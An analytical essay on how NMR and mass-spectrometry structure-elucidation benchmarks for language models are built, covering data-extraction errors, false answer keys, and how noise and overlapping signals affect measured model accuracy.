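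Checking the hydrogen count, like checking the formula, does not distinguish between isomers. If an entry for ethyl acetate were mislabeled as methyl propanoate, the answer key would be wrong, but the count would still match because both compounds have eight hydrogens.

### A published record: dineopentyl sulfite

Han and colleagues print one complete record, for dineopentyl sulfite. Its structure is

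(CH3)3C–CH2–O–S(=O)–O–CH2–C(CH3)3

and the record contains the following data.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Formula and weight | C10H22O3S, 222.35 |
| Hydrogen signals | 3.70 (doublet, 2H, J = 9.6 Hz); 3.53 (doublet, 2H, J = 9.6 Hz); 0.95 (singlet, 18H) |
| Carbon signals | 71.24, 31.65, 26.34 |
| High-resolution mass | [M+H]+, calculated for C10H22SO3: 223.1368 |
| InChI (a second text notation for structures) | blank |

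The hydrogens add up to 2 + 2 + 18 = 22, as they should. Three carbon signals are also right, because the two halves of the molecule give identical signals and each half has three kinds of carbon.

The two doublets show what real data can add. The carbon and oxygen next to each CH2 carry no hydrogens, so by the n + 1 rule the four CH2 hydrogens should give one singlet. But the three oxygens around the sulfur form a pyramid, which puts the two hydrogens of each CH2 in slightly different surroundings, so they have different shifts and split each other. A simulator that uses only the bonds between atoms would give both hydrogens the same shift and predict the singlet. A solver who knows only the textbook rule would have trouble with the measured list.

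The mass line is less satisfactory. The ion [M+H]+ is the molecule plus a hydrogen nucleus, so its composition is C10H23O3S with one electron missing. The masses of the atoms add up to

10 × 12 + 23 × 1.007825 + 3 × 15.994915 + 31.972071 = 223.1368

which is the printed value. Subtracting the electron's mass, 0.0005, gives the correct value of 223.1362. The difference is only about 2.5 parts per million. The line also gives the formula of the neutral molecule, with 22 hydrogens, when the mass is that of an ion with 23.

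More seriously, the line contains no measured mass. Its only number was calculated from the structure that the solver is supposed to find, so a model that requested high-resolution mass data on this compound would receive no experimental evidence.

The last flaw is in the answer key, where the SMILES string has the symbol @@ on the sulfur. This stereochemical mark specifies how the groups around an atom are arranged, and it is meaningful only if all the groups are different. Here two of them are the same neopentyloxy group. The compound's name has no stereochemical label, so the mark probably came from the database lookup or from later processing. Unless the grading software removes meaningless marks before comparing strings, it will score the right structure as wrong when a model leaves out the mark.

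The hydrogen count catches none of these flaws, but other simple checks would.

| Flaw | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| Electron's mass left in | Recalculate the mass from the ion's formula and charge |
| Formula lacks the added hydrogen | Compare the printed formula with the ion label |
| No measured mass | Require both a calculated and a found value |
| Stereocentre with two identical groups | Have RDKit test whether the groups differ, or compare the SMILES with OPSIN's output for the name |
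| Blank InChI | Reject records with empty identifiers |

Han and colleagues say they cross-checked names and structures with PubChem and OPSIN. The comparison may have ignored stereochemistry, or the mark may have been introduced afterwards. One record is not enough to estimate an error rate, although Han and colleagues selected this one for publication.

### Errors in the published data

The mistake with the electron may well have been in the original SI, since it is very common in SI files. Christmann wrote a program that extracts every accurate mass from a PDF, recalculates it and looks for an explanation if the numbers disagree. He ran it on 3,028 SI files from *Organic Letters*, covering 2023 and the first 36 issues of 2024. The files contained 101,883 mass measurements, and the program found problems with 29% of them. The table combines his figures for the two years.

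| Problem | Cases | Share of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Electron's mass ignored | 20,256 | 19.9% |
| Formula short of one hydrogen | 2,979 | 2.9% |
| Formula short of one sodium | 1,072 | 1.1% |
| Rounded mass used for the added atom | 238 | 0.2% |
| Typing errors and swapped digits | 115 | 0.1% |
| Average molecular weight used instead of exact mass | 42 | 0.04% |

Only about 40% of the files with mass data were free of errors, even when Christmann disregarded the electron's mass. Most of the errors would not hurt a test question, however. The electron's mass is too small to change which formula fits, and leaving the added hydrogen or sodium out of a formula mostly breaks a reporting convention. Christmann cites a 2004 survey in which Goodman and colleagues examined 100 data paragraphs from 50 papers and judged published data to be highly accurate, with occasional errors. The two results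 are compatible if the older survey counted only errors that could mislead a chemist.

Some of the rarer errors could do so. In 44 cases, the masses fit the printed formula only after the program added an oxygen atom to it. Christmann also found miscalculated masses that the reported measurements appeared to confirm, although correct measurements should have contradicted them. His program checks only whether the numbers in an entry agree with each other, not whether the formula matches the structure.

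There seems to be no comparable survey for the NMR data, but the rules people use to clean them suggest what goes wrong. Jin and colleagues mention missing symbols and misplaced decimal points. They reject a list if its shifts are out of order or outside the plausible range, or if the number of shifts does not fit the number of atoms. These rules would catch 3.53 written as 35.3 or 0.353, but not as 3.35 if the neighbouring shifts are 3.70 and 0.95, because the list would still be in order.

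None of these checks can detect a structure that the original paper got wrong. If a group misidentified its product but reported the spectra correctly, the question would pair a real peak list with a false answer, and a model that solved the structure correctly would be marked wrong.

### Selecting compounds by hand

A small test can avoid automated extraction. The Anthropic report *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) describes two hand-made sets, one with 20 compounds for predicting spectra from structures and one with 15 for working out structures from spectra. A chemist read preprints on ChemRxiv, chose compounds whose data were complete and consistent, and typed in the peak lists.

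Two rules limited the chemist's freedom to choose favourable cases. Anthropic fixed the list of compounds before running Claude or any of the programs it was compared with, and the chemist took the first fully characterised new compounds in each preprint. Without the second rule, the chemist could easily have picked the compounds with the clearest spectra. The rules still left some room for choice. Kamber does not explain how the preprints were chosen, and the 20 compounds for prediction belong to only four structural families, with five compounds in each.

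The test conditions were also less firmly fixed than the compounds. For seven of the 15 structure problems, the model received the starting materials as well as the spectra. Kamber justifies this partly by saying that accurate prediction on these molecules required the extra information. It sounds as if Anthropic learned this by trying the problems without it. If so, the results influenced the test even though the compounds were locked in advance.

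The exclusions matter more for realism. Kamber left out compounds reported as mixtures of rotamers, which are forms of one molecule that differ by rotation around a bond. Amides and carbamates often have them, and if the rotation is slow enough, each form gives its own set of signals. A chemist who makes such a compound has to recognise that the extra signals do not come from an impurity. Kamber also excluded entries with incomplete or inconsistent data, although chemists regularly work with spectra in which a signal is missing or does not seem to fit.

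Cleaning the data can make questions more or less realistic. Correcting a typing error brings the peak list closer to what the spectrometer recorded, but removing compounds with untidy spectra makes the remaining set easier than laboratory work, even though every spectrum in it is real. Kamber does not say how many compounds were removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

MolQuest's criteria have a similar but weaker effect. They require both spectra and a name that software can convert, but Han and colleagues do not mention excluding rotamers. MolQuest has 530 questions, compared with 15 in the hand-made set, so it can measure a model's success rate far more precisely. The advantage of a hand-made set is that a chemist has looked at every item, including those that would not have triggered a flag.

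Even careful transcription preserves the habits of the person who wrote the entry. In the prediction test, a program sometimes predicted a specific splitting pattern where the published list gave only "m", for multiplet. The program might be right, since "m" often means that the author could not resolve the pattern or did not try, so Kamber counted these cases separately as "lenient" matches. The drawing program ChemDraw scored poorly on exact matches largely because it often gave a specific pattern in these cases.

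### Extraction on a large scale

To collect far more data than people could type in, Wang and colleagues downloaded 5,734,869 open-access articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and searched them for "13C" followed closely by "NMR". This gave 380,220 paragraphs from 58,795 articles. They then used Mistral 7B, a small language model they had trained on paragraphs annotated by chemists, to extract the names, shifts and measurement conditions. The resulting dataset, NMRBank, has 225,809 entries, which come from the articles themselves rather than from separate SI files.

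The model's accuracy depended strongly on how the original authors described their data. The harder of two test sets had 1,022 paragraphs, including 244 with non-standard descriptions. The model extracted both the name and the hydrogen shifts correctly for 78% of the paragraphs, and both the name and the carbon shifts for 80%. These figures somewhat understate its accuracy, because the scoring required an exact match and counted some harmless rewordings as errors.

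The model also gives each extraction a confidence score between 0 and 1. Extractions that scored above 0.8 were completely correct more than 97% of the time. But only 386 of the 1,022 test items scored that high, so a developer who kept only these would lose most of the data, mainly entries in unusual formats.

Converting names into structures removes even more entries. ChemDraw and OPSIN together failed on about 31% of NMRBank's names, leaving 156,621 entries with a structure. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to complicated molecules, particularly natural products, and to trivial names that do not describe the structure. A benchmark built this way will have too few of the molecules that are hardest to name, whose structures are often also hard to solve. MolQuest converts names similarly and is probably affected too.

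*NMRexp* (2025) is larger, with 3.37 million spectra from nearly 200,000 SI files published between 2010 and 2024. Jin and colleagues, who built their training data from it, say its developers combined PDF parsing and language-model extraction with software that recognises drawings of molecules. Reading the drawings avoids relying on names that can't be converted, but the software may misread a bond or an atom. According to the dataset's description, manual checks found that more than 99% of the shifts, splitting patterns, coupling constants and solvents were correct, as were 98% of the molecular skeletons.

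The description does not give the size of the sample behind the 98%. Two errors in a sample of 100 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.2% to 7%, while 20 errors in 1,000 would narrow the range to 1.2% to 3.1%. A file named "B_50_checked" suggests that the check covered only 50 records for boron, the rarest kind of spectrum apart from silicon. A structure with a correct "skeleton" may also have errors in stereochemistry.

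Fang and colleagues avoided much of this work by pooling eight existing sources, and used canonical SMILES to find duplicates. The result, NMRGym, contains measured spectra for 269,999 molecules, but its labels for which atom produces which peak are predictions from the program Mnova. Scoring a model against those labels would test its agreement with Mnova, even though the spectra are authentic.

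### What a 2% error rate does to a test

If a developer draws 500 questions at random from a source in which 2% of the structures are wrong, the expected number of false answer keys is 500 × 0.02 = 10. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3, so the actual number will usually be between 4 and 16. The chance that all 500 keys are correct is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, about 1 in 25,000.

These false keys have little effect on the score of a model of middling ability. If the model can solve half of the questions and never gives the same wrong structure as a false key, its expected score falls from 50% to 49%. That drop is smaller than the standard error of the score, which is more than 2 percentage points on 500 questions.

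False keys matter more as models improve. With ten false keys among 500 questions, a perfect model would score only 98%. A model that solves 95% of the 490 valid questions would fail about 25 of them and be marked wrong on the other ten, so almost 30% of its apparent failures would be mistakes in the key. Anyone who studied those failures to find the model's weaknesses would partly be studying errors from the extraction software.

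The problem is worse if a developer keeps only the questions that current models fail, which is a common way to make a benchmark harder. A question with a false key will nearly always pass this filter, since a correct answer counts as a failure. If the developer reduced the 500 questions to the 50 hardest, all ten false keys might remain, and a fifth of the new test's answer keys would be wrong.

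Software that reads drawings probably also makes more mistakes on large, crowded structures, so wrong answer keys would be more common for larger molecules. A decline in scores with molecular size could then be partly due to these errors rather than the model's ability.

A chemist can find many of the faulty items by looking for questions where several strong models agree on a structure that differs from the key, then comparing both structures with the original supporting information. This would take a few hours for a test of 500 questions, while checking every entry could take weeks. It would miss wrong keys for questions to which the models give different wrong answers, but those errors affect current models' scores less.

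### Raw spectra, access and copyright

Han and colleagues describe MolQuest as containing raw NMR and mass spectra together with their textual interpretations, but the records they print contain only text. The "raw_data" field holds peak lists as the original chemists typed them, after they had separated the compound's peaks from noise and impurities.

*NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) excludes peak lists taken from papers from its evaluation, on the grounds that people make them, that they vary from one chemist to another, and that their biases do not reflect real conditions of use. Its system works directly from instrument files. This is the more demanding standard for a program that will be connected to a spectrometer, but when a chemist pastes a peak list into a language model, the typed list is the realistic input.

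Instrument files are also much harder to get. The three test sets in that evaluation have 247, 15 and 34 molecules, and the largest consists of generally clean spectra of simple compounds that the compilers prepared for teaching. The second set originally had 16 molecules, but one sample turned out to have degraded, so even an accurate raw file can record the wrong substance.

*The value of universally available raw NMR data* lists attempts to build public collections of this data. One, launched in 2004, appears to have vanished, and another has been inactive since 2008. Several of the remaining collections have raw data for only some of their compounds. Developers who want hundreds of recent molecules have little choice but to use the typed lists.

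MolQuest's dataset does not appear to be public as of December 2026. In March 2026, Han and colleagues promised to post the code and questions on GitHub "in the near future", and their paper had a placeholder instead of the data archive's address. NMRBank and NMRexp are available to download.

To protect the journals' copyright, Han and colleagues plan to release structured records but not the original PDFs. Wang and colleagues used only open-access articles, so each NMRBank entry can include the paragraph it came from and the article's PubMed number. A user who doubts a shift can look it up immediately. The dineopentyl sulfite record has only a random identifier, with no source paragraph or reference to an article. Without the original entry, nobody outside the project can tell whether it lacked the measured mass or the extraction software lost it.

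## Noise and overlapping signals

Han and colleagues object that simulated spectra are too clean, but people and software also remove many imperfections from measured spectra before they appear as peak lists in journals. How realistic a question is depends on which imperfections remain in the data given to the model and how large they are.

### Four things called noise

Random baseline noise, the term ξ in the formula for a measured curve, is the jitter that the electronics add at every point of a spectrum. Quadrupling the number of scans doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise affects carbon spectra most, because the instrument detects only carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of carbon atoms.

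Solvent and impurity peaks are real signals from other substances, so extra scans make them clearer too. A solver has to recognise them or notice that they do not fit the formula.

The compound's own shifts also change with the measurement conditions. Hayward, Mureddu and colleagues (2026) report in *CASMDB*, a database for identifying small biological molecules, that pH, temperature and field strength change the observed signals and that public databases record these conditions incompletely. Solvent and concentration also affect the shifts. In Gottlieb and colleagues' tables, the CH2 signal of ethyl acetate differs by 0.25 ppm between solvents, and each value is correct for its own solvent.

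Transcription errors enter last, when someone types or extracts the list. They can be any size.

### From the instrument to the peak list

The spectrometer records a fading radio signal, which software converts into a curve. The operator then sets the zero of the ppm scale, usually from a reference compound or the solvent. If the zero is wrong, every shift in the list is wrong by the same amount.

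Next, software picks out the peaks that rise above a threshold. This step removes nearly all of the baseline noise, but the choice of threshold is a compromise. In a spectrum of 32,768 points with normally distributed noise, about 44 points will exceed a threshold three standard deviations above the baseline by chance, producing dozens of false peaks. At five standard deviations, the expected number falls to about 0.01, but any real signal below that height is left off the list.

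Software such as Mnova then turns the peaks into a table of multiplets, and the chemist deletes the solvent and impurity peaks and types up the rest.

| Step | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up scans | Part of the baseline noise | Weak signals may still be too low to see |
| Setting the ppm scale | Offsets between instruments | A bad reference moves every shift |
| Picking peaks | Nearly all remaining baseline noise | Weak signals vanish, or noise counts as a peak |
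| Grouping lines into multiplets | The shape of the curve | Wrong splitting patterns or atom counts |
| Deleting solvent and impurity peaks | Signals from other substances | Real signals under those peaks vanish too |
| Typing the list | Surplus decimal places and some fine detail | Misprints |

None of these steps removes the effect of solvent, concentration or temperature on the shifts. A published peak list therefore still contains that variation and any misprints, but little of what people usually think of as noise.

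### What happened to the NMR-Challenge spectra

The spectra on NMR-Challenge, the teaching website behind Sharlin and colleagues' test, went through most of these steps. The website's developers recorded them from real samples and warn users to expect solvent signals and sometimes water or other impurities. They also note on the front page that the magnetic field was not ideally uniform in a few cases. An uneven field broadens the lines and makes neighbouring signals harder to separate.

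The developers of the NMR-Challenge website measured its spectra, so Han and colleagues are mistaken in calling the data synthetic. The article they cite for that label is by those same developers. A reader who accepted the label might attribute a gap between scores on NMR-Challenge and MolQuest to MolQuest's use of real data, when both benchmarks use real measurements.

Sharlin and colleagues gave the models Mnova's tables for the 115 problems, partly to keep the prompts short, so the models did not receive the solvent peaks or broadened lines directly. In the ethyl acetate example they print, all three hydrogen signals and all four carbon signals belong to the compound. The researchers describe no separate step for deleting solvent peaks, so Mnova or its operator must have left them out. If the other 114 tables are similar, the test contains measured shifts, areas and couplings but almost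 none of the noise described in the website's warning.

Sharlin and colleagues did this on purpose, to test reasoning separately from the ability to read a figure. They describe the tables as a more abstract representation of the spectra. The choice complicates their comparison with students, who worked from images of the spectra with the peak positions marked. Only the students had to ignore the solvent signals. But Sharlin and colleagues point out that students would have found the text tables hard to use.

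Han and colleagues say that building MolQuest's questions from supporting information preserves noise and overlapping signals, but their typed lists keep none of the noise and only some of the overlap, as ranges marked "m".

### How much do measured shifts vary?

The dataset description for *NMRexp* reports mean absolute errors of 0.026 ppm for hydrogen and 0.206 ppm for carbon from "internal consistency tests", but does not explain what the developers compared. Kuhn includes these figures in a table of prediction errors, but notes that they do not come from a prediction and concern a specialised subset of the data.

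The developers most likely compared separate reports of the same compound. The collection would allow this, since Jin and colleagues found molecules in it with spectra in more than one solvent. The figures would then combine real differences between samples and instruments with extraction errors. If the developers instead extracted the same paragraphs twice, the figures would reflect only the software. Until it is clear which comparison they made, 0.026 and 0.206 ppm are best treated as plausible estimates of how closely two laboratories agree.

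The other figures in the table below measure how far predicted shifts are from published ones. The two middle rows come from Jin and colleagues, who tested several methods on the same collection of literature spectra. The last row comes from Kamber, who asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict the spectra of 20 compounds from their structures.

| Comparison | ¹H (ppm) | ¹³C (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| *NMRexp* consistency test | 0.026 | 0.206 |
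| Jin and colleagues' program, given the solvent | 0.050 | 0.504 |
| HOSE codes, on the same collection | 0.216 | 2.375 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on Kamber's 20 compounds | 0.079 | 1.37 |

Opus 4.7's average error is about three times the consistency figure for hydrogen and almost seven times for carbon. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different compounds. Jin and colleagues tested hydrogen shifts on 176,985 molecules, while Kamber used 20. Some of Kamber's compounds may be hard to predict. The commercial program MestReNova had an average carbon error of 1.48 ppm on the same compounds, slightly worse than Opus 4.7's.

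The rules for pairing predictions with measurements also affect the result. Published lists seldom show which atom produced which signal, so Jin and colleagues sort the predicted and published shifts and compare them in order. Suppose a program predicts 3.5 ppm for one hydrogen and 3.7 ppm for another, and the true values are the other way round. Each prediction is wrong by 0.2 ppm, but after sorting both errors are zero. On a smaller dataset where the assignments are known, sorting reduced their program's measured error from 0.171 to 0.149 ppm for hydrogen and from 0.927 to 0.777 ppm for carbon. Kamber also matched predicted and published peaks to make the differences small.

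Jin and colleagues also discarded spectra with excessively broad peaks, and Kamber excluded hydrogen signals reported as ranges wider than 0.3 ppm when calculating shift errors. Their figures therefore represent the clearer parts of published spectra better than the crowded ones.

Even so, the figures suggest that the small variation between laboratories can matter less than a solver's errors in predicting where signals should appear. Suppose two candidate structures differ by 0.05 ppm in one hydrogen shift. A measurement that varies by 0.026 ppm will often still favour the right candidate, but a solver whose predictions are off by 0.079 ppm on average can't use the difference reliably.

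The table also shows that predictions from HOSE codes, the type of method that nmrdb.org uses by default for carbon, differ from the published carbon shifts by more than ten times the consistency figure. This counts against one of Han and colleagues' complaints, that simulated data lack systematic deviations in peak position. A simulated list looks cleaner than a measured one because it has no gaps or vague entries, but its shifts may be much further from the true values.

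### Averages hide a few large errors

Most published shifts may be close to a good program's predictions while a small number are far from them. Jin and colleagues report both the average error and the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors. If errors followed a normal distribution, the root-mean-square error would be about 1.25 times the average. For their program's carbon predictions with the solvent supplied, it is 2.344 ppm, more than four and a half times the average of 0.504 ppm.

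A mixture of a few large errors and many small ones would produce similar numbers. If one carbon shift in fifty were wrong by 16 ppm and the rest by about 0.2 ppm, the average error would be about 0.5 ppm and the root-mean-square error about 2.3 ppm. The large errors could come from wrongly extracted structures, misprints, or unusual molecules that the program predicts badly, and the two averages are not enough to tell which.

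Measured data probably contain many accurate values and a few gross mistakes, so a developer who wants more realistic simulated shifts should do more than add a small random error to each one. Solvers need different skills for the two kinds of error. They must tolerate small errors when comparing candidates, and reject a gross mistake when all the other evidence contradicts it.

Coupling constants vary less than shifts. At 400 MHz, a shift difference of 0.026 ppm is about 10 Hz, more than the 7 Hz coupling in an ethyl group. But a change of solvent or a bad reference tends to move a whole multiplet together, so the spacing inside it hardly changes. In the vinylphenol entry described earlier, the two published values for the same coupling differed by only 0.1 Hz. This makes splitting patterns especially useful evidence when the signals do not overlap.

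### Why signals overlap

Chemists report shifts in ppm so that spectra from different magnets are comparable, and couplings in hertz because they do not depend on the magnet. Multiplying a ppm value by the instrument's frequency in megahertz converts it to hertz, so 1 ppm is 300 Hz on a 300 MHz instrument and 600 Hz on a 600 MHz instrument.

A triplet with a coupling of 7 Hz has three lines 7 Hz apart, so it spans 14 Hz on any instrument. In ppm, its width is

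14 / 300 = 0.047 ppm at 300 MHz

14 / 600 = 0.023 ppm at 600 MHz

A stronger magnet therefore makes each multiplet narrower on the ppm scale and leaves more room between signals. Suppose the centres of two such triplets are 0.03 ppm apart, like the signals at 7.60 and 7.63 ppm in the C19H19N3O3 question. At 600 MHz the centres are 18 Hz apart and the triplets do not overlap. At 300 MHz they are only 9 Hz apart. If the first triplet then has lines at −7, 0 and 7 Hz, the second has lines at 2, 9 and 16 Hz, so the two sets interleave. A chemist has to work out which lines belong together, and if the lines are broad, some of them will merge.

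A simulated peak list that gives each signal separately avoids overlap at any field strength. A developer could restore some of the difficulty by choosing an instrument frequency, calculating the width of each multiplet, and merging overlapping signals into a single range. The same molecule could then appear in questions at 300 MHz and 600 MHz, with everything else unchanged.

### Second-order coupling

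The n + 1 rule works when the distance between two signals, in hertz, is much larger than the coupling between them. As the signals get closer, the lines change height and position, which chemists call second-order coupling.

The simplest case is two hydrogens that couple only to each other. Let Δ be the difference between their shifts in hertz, and let

D = √(Δ² + J²)

The spectrum has four lines, two on each side of the midpoint. The inner lines are (D − J)/2 from the midpoint and have a relative height of 1 + J/D. The outer lines are (D + J)/2 away and have a relative height of 1 − J/D. When Δ is large, J/D is close to zero and the lines form two ordinary doublets with lines of equal height.

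The dineopentyl sulfite record is a mild example. The centres of its two doublets are 0.17 ppm apart, so D is 51 Hz on the 300 MHz instrument that recorded them. J is 9.6 Hz, which makes J/D 0.19, and the inner lines should be nearly one and a half times as tall as the outer ones. The published list reasonably calls both signals doublets, but it omits the uneven heights that would confirm that the two hydrogens split each other.

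The distortion is much stronger when Δ is as small as J. With both at 10 Hz, D is 14.1 Hz and the inner lines are almost six times as tall as the outer ones. If the spectrum is weak relative to the baseline noise, the outer lines could fall below the threshold for picking peaks. The peak list would look clean but contain only the inner pair, 4.1 Hz apart. A solver would probably read the pair as a doublet with a coupling of 4.1 Hz, when the real coupling is 10 Hz.

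A stronger magnet often reduces second-order effects, but it cannot remove all of them. MolQuest's record for C9H8O3S, measured at 400 MHz, lists five hydrogens in the region typical of benzene rings, as a two-hydrogen multiplet, a one-hydrogen triplet of triplets and another two-hydrogen multiplet. This fits a benzene ring with one substituent. The hydrogens at positions 2 and 6 have the same shift, as do those at positions 3 and 5. But hydrogen 2 couples strongly to its neighbour, hydrogen 3, and hardly at all to hydrogen 5 across the ring. The n + 1 rule does not cover this case at any field strength, and "m, 2H" is a fair description of the resulting complicated pattern.

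### What "m" leaves out

The C19H19N3O3 question in ChemIQ lists one of its simulated signals as "ddd, J = 7.88, 1.41, 0.51 Hz, 1H". Here "ddd" means a doublet of doublets of doublets, eight lines produced by three unequal couplings. On a benzene ring, a coupling near 8 Hz usually comes from a hydrogen on the next carbon, one of 1 to 3 Hz from a hydrogen two carbons away, and one below 1 Hz from a hydrogen on the opposite side. If the signal comes from such a ring, this entry indicates where three other hydrogens are.

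The eight lines form two groups of four, each 1.92 Hz wide. In a routine spectrum, where lines are often about 1 Hz wide, the 0.51 Hz splitting would normally be invisible, and a chemist might report only the large coupling. That splitting is also about the size of the typical error in predicted couplings. Kamber found that the couplings predicted by the Claude models were off by about 0.5 Hz on average, although this figure comes from only 33 published couplings.

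In a published NMR peak list, an entry marked "m, 2H" gives only a rough position and the number of hydrogens. The "m", for multiplet, can mean that two separate signals overlap, that one signal has second-order coupling, that the field was uneven, or that the author did not try to analyse the pattern. A solver cannot tell which. A simulated entry without this ambiguity makes a question easier, regardless of how accurate its shifts are.

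When the task is to predict a spectrum, graders also have to decide what counts as a match for "m". The "lenient" matches in Kamber's report are one of four groups:

| Published pattern | Predicted pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, such as doublet | The same | Exact |
| "m" | Any specific pattern | Lenient |
| Specific | A different pattern, or "m" | Wrong |
| Any | No prediction for that hydrogen | Missing |

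The leniency works in one direction only, so a program gets no credit for answering "m" when the published pattern is specific. A predicted triplet counts as lenient when the published entry is "m", even if a clearer spectrum would show a doublet of doublets. The lenient group therefore contains an unknown mixture of right and wrong predictions, and Kamber was right to report it separately from exact matches. All 401 hydrogens stay in the total, so a program cannot improve its score by skipping the difficult ones.

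In structure elucidation tasks, the grader checks only the final molecule. An "m" (multiplet) in the question therefore gives the model less information but does not affect grading.

### An experiment with two false peaks

The noise added to ChemIQ's Free-Wilson questions was too small to test much. *Enhancing molecular structure elucidation with reasoning-capable LLMs* (Priessner, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) added false peaks to simulated spectra and also tested measured spectra of the same 34 molecules, which weigh between 180 and 420 daltons. The main evidence is the HSQC spectrum, which pairs hydrogens with carbons.

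Three specialist programs start from a guess at the structure and propose candidates of almost the same molecular weight. One of them also uses the spectra. A matching program predicts an HSQC spectrum for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well the predicted peaks fit the observed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then comments on the best five candidates, using drawings of the molecules and the lists of matched peaks. Finally, DeepSeek-R1 uses this material to rerank the five.

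Priessner and colleagues ran the procedure under five conditions. In three of them, the starting guess was the correct molecule. In the other two, it was a regioisomer, a molecule with the same parts attached at different positions. The table shows how many of the 34 correct structures ranked first.

| Spectra | Starting guess | Matching program | After DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Correct | 29 | 32 |
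| Simulated | Regioisomer | 29 | 29 |
| Simulated, two false peaks added | Correct | 17 | 29 |
| Measured | Correct | 14 | 23 |
| Measured | Regioisomer | 7 | 8 |

The paper's abstract gives the language model's accuracy gains as 26.4%, and 35.3% with false peaks, but these are percentage points. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 67.6% on measured spectra, a gain of nine molecules, and from 50.0% to 85.3% with false peaks, a gain of twelve. Priessner and colleagues' supplementary file gives a starting figure of 10 molecules instead of 14 for the measured spectra, which would make the gain 13 molecules, or about 38 points. The file does not explain the difference.

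Neither percentage measures how often unknown compounds were solved. When the starting guess was correct, the input already contained the answer. One of the three programs, which recovered the correct structure every time in a separate test on simulated data, splits the guessed molecule into possible starting materials and predicts what they would form. The language model then had to pick the correct structure from at most five candidates. This resembles the everyday task of confirming an expected product, and is much easier than proposing a structure from the spectra alone.

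### Why the false peaks upset the matching program

One false peak was at the position of DMSO, a common solvent, with shifts of 2.52 ppm for hydrogen and 39.57 ppm for carbon. The other was an arbitrary artefact with a carbon shift of 103.42 ppm. The article gives the artefact's hydrogen shift as 2.52 ppm in one place and 3.25 ppm in another. A prompt in the supplementary file has 3.25 ppm, so that is probably the value used.

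The same prompt lists ten observed peaks for an oxazole with two benzene rings, along with the predicted peak that the program matched to each. The eight real peaks fit almost perfectly, with errors that add up to 0.123. The program also matched the DMSO peak and the artefact to atoms in the molecule, with errors of 0.969 and 2.351. These two errors make up 96% of the total, so a wrong candidate could score better than the correct one just because one of its atoms happened to fit a false peak better.

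A chemist would recognize the DMSO peak and discard it, and a language model that has learned the usual solvent shifts could do the same. The prompt also helped by listing impurities, solvents and noise as possible explanations for a mismatch. The experiment therefore compares a program that could not reject peaks with a model whose prompt indicated that it might need to. A fairer baseline would first use a short lookup table to delete known solvent peaks.

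In one published case, the correct molecule contained a morpholine ring and had the worst matching error of the five candidates, 4.547. DeepSeek-R1 chose it anyway because two observed peaks fitted the ring's CH2 groups, and suggested that a deviation at one atom might explain the high error. The model evidently gave more weight to a recognisable group than to the total error, which is a useful skill, but the published extract of its reasoning does not mention a solvent peak or show that it identified the false peaks.

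### Do false peaks stand in for real data?

The same 34 molecules appear in each condition, so the experiment is close to a paired test. With a correct starting guess, the matching program identified 12 fewer molecules when false peaks were added and 15 fewer with measured spectra. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-R1, which identified 3 fewer with false peaks and 9 fewer with measured spectra. A developer who tested the language model only with false peaks would have badly underestimated how much harder the measured data were.

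The measured spectra probably contained few false peaks, because Priessner and colleagues picked the peaks by hand, using the correct structures as a guide, and would have left out signals that did not belong. The main remaining problem was the disagreement between predicted and measured shifts. This disagreement was tiny in the simulated conditions, as the eight well-matched peaks in the prompt show. Recognising a solvent peak does not help a model choose between two isomers when the predicted shifts for both are slightly wrong.

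The language model also could not have prevented some of the failures on measured spectra. The supplementary file reports its 23 successes as 82.1%, which implies a total of 28 molecules, not 34. If the other six had no correct structure among the five candidates, they account for more than half of the 11 failures. The problem was far worse when the starting guess was a regioisomer. Starting from the same regioisomers, DeepSeek-R1 picked the right structure for 29 molecules on simulated spectra but only eight on measured spectra. The file reports that only nine molecules had a valid set of candidates for the measured spectra, so most of the drop must have arisen when the specialist programs proposed candidates.

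The other five language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, scored close to DeepSeek-R1. On measured spectra with a correct guess, they found between 20 and 22 of the 34 structures. With so few molecules, a score of 23 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the models reliably.

Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. Priessner and colleagues ran five molecules six times each, and the ranking never changed for three of them. They describe this as high reasoning stability, but only one of the three had the right structure in first place, and the other two were wrong in all six runs. For one of those two, removing Claude's comments on the drawings made DeepSeek-R1 right every time, because it went back to choosing the structure with the lowest matching error. Overriding the error values had produced the right answer for the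 morpholine compound but the wrong one for this molecule.

The artefact test put both false peaks at the same positions in every spectrum. Priessner and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only a narrow range of noise, and note that real spectra may contain several overlapping impurity signals.

### Testing on curves and images

Models that take the spectrum itself as input, as a curve or an image, are exposed to more of the original noise, but developers usually clean these data too. *End-to-end molecular structure elucidation from multimodal NMR spectra images using vision transformers* describes a specialist model that was trained on simulated spectra and tested on measured spectra of 226 molecules. The measured spectra come from a collection that Van Bramer and Bastin assembled for teaching undergraduates. The spectra were recorded mostly on 400 MHz instruments with deuterated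 chloroform as the solvent, and Van Bramer and Bastin processed and checked them by hand.

To prepare the test set, scripts divided each curve into bins, removed the solvent and reference peaks, and rescaled the heights to between 0 and 1. Baseline noise, line shapes and overlap can survive this treatment, although two lines that fall into the same bin become one. The scripts removed solvent peaks by deleting fixed ranges of the ppm scale, which is simple and repeatable but can also delete real signals. For example, the leftover chloroform peak lies among the signals of hydrogens on benzene rings, so a compound with a signal there could lose it. A chemist looking at the original curve might notice that the peak was too large to be solvent alone.

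Training on measured data may still not expose a model to noise either. *Automated Determination of the Molecular Substructure from Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Spectra* describes neural networks trained only on experimental spectra from nmrshiftdb2, because computed spectra may lack impurities and instrument-specific artefacts. This is a good reason to prefer measured curves, but a weaker one when the data are text files of peaks and coupling constants, since whoever prepared the files may have already removed the impurities.

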